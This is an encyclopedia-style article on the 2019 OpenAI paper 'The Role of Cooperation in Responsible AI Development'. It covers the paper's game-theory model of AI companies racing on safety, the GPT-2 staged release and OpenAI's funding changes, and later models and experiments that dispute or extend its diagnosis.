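# "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development": OpenAI's 2019 Paper and the Debate It Joined

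## The paper and its setting at OpenAI in 2018 and 2019

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* is a policy paper published on 10 July 2019 by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI. Askell is a philosopher, Brundage a policy researcher and Hadfield a scholar of law and economics. They argue that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like, and that the companies can counter this by cooperating on safety while still competing to build better systems. The paper names five factors that make such cooperation more likely and four strategies for strengthening them. It contains a small game-theory model but no data on how AI companies behave, and the three describe it as the start of a research programme.

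On the same day, OpenAI published a shorter version for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Askell and Brundage are credited again, with Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, in place of Hadfield.

### The ideas behind the argument

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. The driver can buy another brand next time, but pedestrians have to rely on courts and regulators. Where those are weak, the manufacturer pays little for the harm to pedestrians and has little reason to spend money on preventing it. Some AI products also harm people who didn't buy them. For example, biased software that scores defendants before trial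 hurts the accused, who had no part in buying it.

A first-mover advantage is what a company gains by being first to develop or sell a technology. It can patent its discoveries or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others bid for them. Safety testing takes time, so the bigger this advantage, the more a company gives up by testing for longer.

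When several companies are in that position, a race to the bottom on safety can follow. One company cuts back on testing and gains a few weeks. Its rivals now have a worse chance of coming first, so they cut back too. Once all of them have done so, their chances are roughly what they were before, but their products are riskier.

This is a collective action problem, in which all parties would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. It can arise even when nobody is reckless. In the blog post, OpenAI imagined a company that has not yet properly tested an image-recognition model in the real world. The company knows this but releases the model anyway because it fears that a competitor will reach the market first, and it hopes that its limited in-house tests are enough.

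Some collective action problems are good for the public. A price war hurts sellers but benefits buyers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop competing sellers from agreeing to end it. Other collective action problems, such as pollution, harm the public, and Askell and colleagues put unsafe AI in this group, so they have to be careful with the word "cooperate". In their usage, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, even while it tries to win all of its rivals' customers, and defects if it lets that investment fall below that level. Responsible development here means developing AI whose risks of harm are tolerable to most people and backed by adequate evidence.

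### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had publicly expressed concern about races in AI development before its 2019 paper. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in April 2018 it published a Charter, a short statement of principles for its work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the section on long-term safety, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

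Askell and colleagues quote this promise as an example of a step companies can take when close competition threatens safety. The commitment is unusual because it binds only one company. It is also loose, because the Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is value-aligned or how likely it is to succeed, so OpenAI would in practice decide both. The promise is in tension with a statement a few lines further down in the Charter that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence on AGI's effects. Taken together, the two statements mean that OpenAI would keep competing until near the end of the race.

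In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), published a new list of principles, *Our principles*, that did not include the promise. He wrote instead that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, read the omission as the end of the commitment. But the 2018 Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is not clear that the company has withdrawn the promise.

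### The staged release of GPT-2

In the Charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Ten months later, on 14 February 2019, it acted on that prediction when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. It could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, though OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that getting a good sample took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

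Machine-learning researchers normally share their models. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, saying that people could use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI recognized that some researchers could rebuild the model, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May 2019 it adopted a policy of "staged release", publishing larger versions at intervals. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, an OpenAI report by Solaiman, Brundage, Clark, Askell and colleagues (2019), gives the sequence of releases and corrects the sizes of the two smallest models, which were first announced as 117 and 345 million parameters.

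| Month in 2019 | Size of model made public | What else OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger models with selected research partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model, with a detector for text written by it |

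The cooperation paper appeared between the second and third of these steps. In footnote 58, Askell and colleagues call the release an "experiment in responsible publication" and suggest that such experiments may make it less risky for organisations to work together on research into systems that could be misused.

Many people disliked the experiment. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, records that some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, while others proposed that it rename itself "ClosedAI". EFF, an American digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was correct but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others defended the experiment. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the machine-learning magazine The Gradient, argued that fake media had never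 been so easy to make and that developers have to consider how what they release could be misused.

Crootof, a law professor who had commented on a draft of the cooperation paper, raised a problem that goes beyond GPT-2. A company may overstate a risk to keep a valuable system to itself, and outsiders can mistake this for caution. She argued that developers should disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. This matters for cooperation between rivals because a company is unlikely to match a competitor's sacrifice if it thinks the sacrifice is a business tactic.

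Several developers matched OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2 without any formal agreement. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it knew of no public release of a full-size model. Hugging Face withheld the large version of its chatbot. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of Grover, a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument, according to Crootof. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, said that he had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to publish it, but decided against it to help establish a norm of responsible release. OpenAI described these events under the heading "Coordination is difficult, but possible". The difficulty was partly mundane, since people had to talk candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact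 at another organisation.

Other developers released larger language models between August and November, and OpenAI said it was continuing its own release schedule for GPT-2 mainly to give the field a complete test case. It reported mixed findings with the final release. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

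That last finding is hard to interpret. The model may never have been dangerous, or nine months of delay and publicity may have helped. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Altman has since taken the first view, calling the fear about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) noted that some still recommend staged release but that it fails easily. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and the model's weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted version went up.

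### The profit cap and Microsoft's billion

While OpenAI was experimenting with holding a model back, it was changing how it raised money. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the original nonprofit. Unlike a nonprofit, the new company could offer investors a return and employees a stake. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, that it had decided to grow much faster than planned, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff.

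The cap was meant to reconcile this with the mission. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor and expected them to be lower. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also repeated the Charter's promise in stronger terms, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even with no payout to investors, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

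Askell and colleagues argue that a race becomes more dangerous as the gap between winning and losing widens. A cap on returns narrows that gap for investors. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a later OpenAI post, says the cap was there so that the company would have no incentive to chase unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophic. But a cap of 100 times the investment still allowed very large returns.

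On 22 July 2019, twelve days after the paper appeared, OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling its technology. In March, OpenAI had hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. By July, it intended to license some of its pre-AGI technology. OpenAI (2019) explained that computing power required a lot of capital and that building a product of its own would have changed its focus. In the joint press release, Microsoft (2019) and OpenAI promised to accelerate breakthroughs in AI and to keep to shared principles on ethics and trust.

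Askell and colleagues do not discuss any of this, but their paper on how competition puts pressure on safety came from a company that was then taking on investors in order to keep up. This does not show that OpenAI was cutting safety work, and the documents of 2019 contain no evidence that it was. The journalist Karen Hao wrote about the company in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020, after three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. In a passage quoted in the online forum thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)*, she wrote that OpenAI had allowed "a fierce competitiveness" and the pressure for funding to erode its ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. That is her judgement of the company's motives, drawn largely from people who spoke anonymously.

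In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap on investors' returns, with the nonprofit still overseeing the company. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued over its move toward profit-making, but in May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had filed too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

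By then the people behind the paper and the blog post had moved to other organizations. In 2021 Clark co-founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals, and Askell joined him there the same year. Brundage stayed at OpenAI until October 2024 and later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Hadfield moved to Johns Hopkins University.

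## The paper's argument, step by step

### Why the usual incentives may be weaker for AI

Most companies have selfish reasons to make their products safe. Customers pay less for things that might hurt them, accidents harm a company's reputation, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues take this account from the law and economics of product safety. They think these incentives also apply to AI companies, but more weakly, and they give five reasons why.

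One problem is that customers know little about what they are buying. They can't check the safety of aviation software or a complex machine-learning model themselves, and even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. Customers could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but by then the accidents will already have happened, and some can't be undone.

Companies and regulators lack information too. Nobody can test a system on every input it might receive. An overconfident developer may therefore skip precautions it would have paid for had it understood the risk. A regulator who can't measure the risk may write rules that are too strict or too lax.

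Harm to third parties adds to the problem. Some of this harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, is too diffuse for any court to attribute to one company. Some could be too large for any company to pay for. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it may give the worst disasters too little weight. Future generations may also suffer, and they can't sue or switch to a competitor.

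Regulation could in principle fill these gaps, but Askell and colleagues expect it to be hard to get right. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge. If one country's rules are strict, companies can move abroad, and countries may simply end up competing to attract them. Rules made only after a problem occurs may also be too slow for systems that act faster than people can, like the trading algorithms behind stock-market "flash crashes".

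The last reason is more speculative. If AI progress comes in sudden leaps, one company might get years ahead, for example with tools for cyberattack and defence a decade more advanced than anyone else's. It could profit from its lead without waiting for customers to judge the product, and a lawsuit would come too late to restrain it.

Askell and colleagues reason from general economics and don't estimate how strong the incentives on AI companies are. They address the obvious objection that drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market first, yet don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the "bottom" in that industry to a level most people accept. So competition leads to a race to the bottom only when the penalties for selling something unsafe are also weak.

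### How one company's cut spreads

A company that is certain to be first will spend money on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. If it has rivals, moving faster also improves its place in the race, so it has a reason to spend less on safety, and each company's cut gives the others a reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues take this idea of a race to the bottom from a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

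Askell and colleagues say the cuts could continue until winning is barely worth it, even counting all the advantages of being first. In a footnote, they add that a company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all, because it expects a rival's system to harm it even more.

This argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit AI may not offer. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, watch how customers react and find out what regulators want, and some business research finds that they often do better than pioneers. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. Their argument also applies to a race with no finishing line. Companies that compete indefinitely to stay slightly ahead feel the same pressure as long as the gaps between them are small, because a company with a long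 lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" also assumes that companies care only about profit, though its authors don't believe this. They warn that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They defend the assumption by arguing that other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, nearly always favour safety, so leaving them out gives a worst case. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a company can also have a public-spirited reason to hurry. OpenAI's own Charter gave one when it said that the company had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turned out.

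### The payoff table and the trust threshold

Askell and colleagues use a game to find out when a company would cooperate anyway. In the game, two companies each choose whether to cooperate on safety or defect. The letters below stand for what one company expects to get.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

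So a is the value of mutual cooperation, b of being the only careful company, c of being the only careless one, and d of mutual defection. Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then the better choice if

p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d

Askell and colleagues speak of a minimum "trust threshold" that depends on the payoffs, but they don't write out a formula. One follows from their inequality. Collecting the terms gives

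p·(a−c) > (1−p)·(d−b)

On the left is the gain from matching a cooperative rival, weighted by the chance of having one. On the right is the loss from being careful alone, weighted by the chance of that. If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, solving for p gives

p > (d−b) / ((a−c) + (d−b))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. Both conditions are essential. If a is smaller than c while d is greater than b, no value of p satisfies the inequality.

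Suppose a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 3p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Any game in which c > a > d > b is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with the story behind the name. Two arrested robbers are held in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept quiet. According to the same entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

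The next table changes the payoffs a little at a time. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Situation | a | b | c | d | Cooperating pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | never |
| A penalty of 2 for defecting alone | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | if p is above 1/2 |
| The same penalty, and a smaller loss for cooperating alone | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | if p is above 1/3 |
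| A penalty of 2 for any company that defects | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | always |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trusting a rival doesn't give a company a reason to be careful. Even if it is certain its rival will be careful, it earns 4 by cutting corners and only 3 by being careful too. Trust starts to matter once a penalty lowers c below a, and a company needs less of it when the loss from being careful alone is smaller. In the last row, which is closest to a law that fines every unsafe developer, a company cooperates without having to trust anyone.

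When a company is penalized for being the only one to defect, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. Askell and colleagues count both this game and the Prisoner's Dilemma as collective action problems, because their definition only requires that each company expects to do better by defecting, given what it believes about the others. They point out that the Stag Hunt is easier to solve. If AI companies are in a Stag Hunt, talks or inspections might remove the suspicion that keeps them from cooperating, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs first.

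### What the model leaves out

Askell and colleagues call their picture of cooperation "overly simplified". The model gives companies only two options, though real companies can spend any amount on safety. They can also defect unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of a small safety budget. The model also assumes that each company understands exactly what the other is doing. In practice, a company may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and if the agreement is vague, there may be no clear breach to respond to.

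The model is also too pessimistic, in their view, because it assumes the game happens once, while real companies deal with each other for years. A company that cheats can expect retaliation later, which lowers c, and one that cooperates can expect cooperation in return, which raises a. With enough repetition, a Prisoner's Dilemma can come to resemble a Stag Hunt. For a company, trust then means believing that its rival will cooperate if it does and stop cooperating if it doesn't. Some forgiveness also helps, since otherwise one misunderstanding can start a spiral of distrust.

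This is a fair point, but it assumes that companies can see when a rival cuts safety work and have time to retaliate. The paper puts both assumptions in doubt. Askell and colleagues note that very fast progress would make AI development more like a single round.

### The five factors

Each of the five factors corresponds to one term in the inequality. High Trust means a higher p. In the blog post, OpenAI suggested that companies could build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, committing publicly to a high standard and working together on safety benchmarks. Shared Upside means a higher a. The post's example is Risk Salon, a series of events where people who handle fraud, risk and compliance at different companies exchange information because they all benefit.

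Low Exposure means a higher b, so a company loses less if it is careful and its rival isn't. OpenAI illustrated this with the European Union's rules on hazardous substances in electronics. Manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the EU. A manufacturer that switched had little to fear from a competitor that didn't, because the competitor couldn't sell there.

Low Advantage means a lower c. A company that makes USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, since its plugs won't fit most devices. Shared Downside means a lower d. The worse the outcome when everyone is careless, the stronger the reason to cooperate. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

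These examples explain the terms well, but both are easier cases than AI. A customer notices at once that a plug doesn't fit, whereas a shortcut in safety testing can stay hidden for years. In the solder example, a law protected the careful manufacturers. Neither example is evidence that AI companies could bring about the same change by themselves.

Footnote 43 says that the first company's incentive to cooperate grows as c rises and b falls, which is backwards. The main text and the inequality are correct. The notation probably caused the mistake. Askell and colleagues assign letters to the cells of the table, so b and c swap roles for the second company, and the footnote would be correct for that company.

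The factors also affect one another. When two companies are closely matched, each has more to gain by defecting, so c is high. Each knows the other has this incentive, so p falls as well. Disagreement about risk also makes cooperation less likely. A company that thinks the dangers are exaggerated sees little harm in skimping on safety. Its more cautious rivals then trust it less and expect more harm if it gets ahead.

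### The four strategies

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies that they call "robustly desirable", meaning that each should help substantially with at least one factor and is unlikely to do much harm to the others.

Askell and colleagues would start by correcting false beliefs. Some people think that safety risks can be ignored, or that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Others care too much about beating a rival and too little about their own results. Correcting these mistakes changes the payoffs companies perceive, which drive their choices. It can also raise trust if companies learn that their rivals share their worries, and that the rivals know the worries are shared. They cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race, and warn against hostile talk about AI races, which could be self-fulfilling.

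The second strategy is joint research, within the limits of antitrust law. Companies could work together on formally verifying AI systems (proving properties of their behaviour mathematically), on benchmarks and datasets for safety research, or on defences against faked audio and video. A shared solution to a safety problem makes it easier for companies to be cautious, which serves Low Exposure and Low Advantage. Working together also lets each company see what the others are doing, which builds High Trust. Projects with wide public benefits, in health for example, add to Shared Upside. The paper also lists basic AI research as possible joint work. It doesn't discuss the risk that pooling this research could bring the leading companies closer together, which by its own account makes defection more tempting.

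Next, Askell and colleagues propose that companies open themselves to oversight. A company can explain its release decisions, let outsiders visit, or pay people to find flaws in its systems. They expect this to raise trust, reduce companies' fear that they alone are being careful, and make cheating less attractive. They don't want total transparency, since some code and data are private or dangerous. They suggest that rivals open up in small steps, so that neither has much to gain by backing out at any step. They cite autonomous weapons as an example of what happens without such tools. Some parties have refused strict rules on the ground that nobody could check whether the others were obeying.

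The remaining strategy is to reward high standards and punish low ones, which could improve all five factors together. Askell and colleagues list praise, public criticism, economic rewards, legal penalties and, specific to AI, early access to the newest computing hardware. In a footnote, they add that companies could agree in advance to share the winnings of the race.

The strategies are sensible, but the factors don't help much in choosing between them. Askell and colleagues link three of the four strategies to all five factors and the other, openness, to four, and they don't estimate the size of any effect. The payoff table is more useful for choosing. If companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public promise or a lab visit achieves little unless defection also becomes less profitable, and incentives are the most direct of the four ways to make it so.

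### Sanctions in the nuclear and chemical industries

Askell and colleagues touch on this in a footnote comparing two industries that tried to regulate themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry started in 1989. They suggest that government backing may explain the difference. Under an agreement with INPO, a federal agency called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep watch over the scheme and punish companies severely enough to matter.

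The two programmes began in much the same way. The chemical industry acted after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company, including those not involved. In the paper's terms, both industries had a strong Shared Downside. The programmes differed in what happened to members who didn't do their part.

Responsible Care had more than 100 recommended management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. The trade association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for breaking the programme's rules. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, allowing for plant size and the kind of chemicals they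 made. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. Between 1990 and 1996, members cut their emissions no faster than companies outside the programme.

In some of King and Lenox's calculations, members improved more slowly than non-members. Sundararajan and Cohen (2015), in *Self-Regulation and Innovation*, which Askell and colleagues cite for the comparison, state this as fact. King and Lenox were more careful. The difference lost its statistical significance when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, and they thought members might have reported their emissions more fully. They were more confident that membership hadn't sped up improvement. The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period they studied.

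INPO had more enforcement power. According to Sundararajan and Cohen, its inspectors found severe faults at a Philadelphia nuclear plant in the 1980s and worked with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to get them fixed. The criticism was so harsh that several top executives lost their jobs. INPO describes its current powers in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member. INPO's evaluations affect what members pay for insurance, and it can suspend a member that won't cooperate. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator hasn't told the NRC, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

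INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, arguing that staff speak frankly only if outsiders won't see the results. So the openness that Askell and colleagues recommend needn't mean publishing everything, as long as someone with power over the company sees the important information.

Two industries are too few to prove that sanctions explain the different results. INPO has 22 members, while the chemical association had about 180, and a small group is easier to watch. American nuclear operators also compete in only some parts of the country. AI companies compete for the same customers nearly everywhere, so one that spends more on safety than its rivals has more to lose than a nuclear operator does.

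## Is it really a collective action problem? The dispute over the diagnosis

### The model behind the race to the bottom

The best formal case that competition erodes safety predates OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a number μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, the teams' capabilities differ little, so a team can easily get ahead by lowering its safety level.

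Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes that victory riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

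s = μ/(en)

If μ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for some illustrative values:

| Teams (n) | Weight of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
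| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In all these cases the most capable team wins, just as it would have if every team had been careful. The cuts in safety don't change who wins and only add danger, which is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe. The teams in the model make these cuts even though they know the odds of disaster and would suffer from it themselves.

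Lower enmity always reduces the danger, while more teams usually increase it. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a similar result for the number of teams. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. The 2013 model has one exception, in which extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ at 10 and e at 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

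### Does openness make the race more dangerous?

The last three columns of the table are a problem for anyone who recommends openness. Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has an added reason to cut corners. Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the 2013 model covers different levels of information, but they don't discuss this result.

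One reply is that openness about safety practice is different from openness about capability. This is right as far as the model goes, because its teams learn about each other's capabilities but cannot inspect a rival's precautions before choosing their own, or offer to be careful if the rival is. So the model has no bearing on whether a company should publish its testing procedures or let inspectors in. Armstrong and colleagues also warn in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

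In practice, the two kinds of openness are hard to separate. A company that publishes the results of tests for dangerous abilities also tells its rivals how capable its system is. Some measures that Askell and colleagues suggest, such as explaining how particular systems work or releasing their code, directly reveal what a system can do.

Knowing a rival's capability can sometimes make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In this model, pacing (deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up) is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build a big lead before its rival responds.

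The two models give different results because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and reacting. AI companies have so far had months or years to react to each other, which favours the second model. If the final stretch of development were too fast for that, the 2013 warning would apply again. Its safest case, in which teams have no knowledge of capabilities, is no longer possible because companies sell access to their models and anyone can measure them. That leaves partial or full knowledge, and full knowledge is safer in the last row of the table.

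### When unsafe racing is a problem, and for whom

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), published in the same month as the OpenAI paper, models a race that isn't always a collective action problem. Developers must complete a number of rounds to win a large prize, and they earn a smaller benefit in each round. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a higher speed s (here meaning speed), but they risk a personal setback that wipes out their earnings. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that is always unsafe and proportionally lower for one that is only sometimes unsafe. Monitors may also catch unsafe developers, who then earn nothing for that round. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most.

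If the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe ones also share it and get there s times faster, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Mutual safety is therefore better for them if p is above 1 − 1/s. A lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, though, so the temptation is stronger than that comparison suggests, and safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With a speed of 1.5, this gives three zones:

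| Zone | Risk of a setback (p) | Better for the developers together | What spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | above 78% | safe | safe |
| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe |
| Innovation | below 33% | unsafe | unsafe |

Only the dilemma zone is a collective action problem. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps there, changes little in the compliance zone and does harm in the innovation zone. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. If the end of the race is far off, safe strategies mostly prevail, and developers can even be too cautious for their collective good.

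Welfare in this model is the developers' average payoff, so a race in which each developer has a 30% chance of ruin counts as beneficial. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, such as the pedestrians in the Volkswagen example. Counting that harm would shrink the innovation zone, so the zone is weak evidence against regulating AI companies.

Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build products on it. Competition among the product makers generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider, however, may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates. This fits the 2019 paper's point that market forces protect safety when customers can judge and reward it.

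### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this kind in pairs. In each round, players chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up that had language models play the same game, the winner's prize was 100 and the unsafe move paid more in every round, whatever the rival did.

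The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. Across 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, in the fullest version of the analysis.

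That finding resembles the way Askell and colleagues expect one company's cut to spread, but it comes from an exploratory analysis that the experimenters ran after their predictions had failed. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. Being ahead made unsafe play less likely, but the effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The players were also individuals gambling with their own winnings, and a setback hurt nobody else.

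### What later authors take from the 2019 paper

Fernández Domingos and Han cite Askell and colleagues for the idea that race rhetoric and strategic competition may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. Fudenberg and Koh list the paper among works that analyse AI competition without a formal model, although it does include a small payoff table.

The fullest borrowing is in a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which retells the race to the bottom and the comparison with the drug industry almost step by step, though it dates the paper to 2024. The paper offered the race as a pessimistic scenario, but the chapter presents it as a description of AI development today. None of these works tests the diagnosis against data on AI companies, so their citations show that the argument is influential, not that it is correct.

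### The case that racing is a mistake

Some researchers think the race is largely a misunderstanding. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Countries have a reason to race for nuclear weapons because the first to get one can use it on an enemy without being harmed itself. But a company that deploys a badly misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers never intended, is among the victims. So Shah doubts that competition will push companies to build more powerful systems despite known safety failures. A critic objected that nuclear powers have often run risks that could have destroyed them too. Shah answered that they took those risks because they were in a race, and that the original cause of that race is missing in the case of AI accidents.

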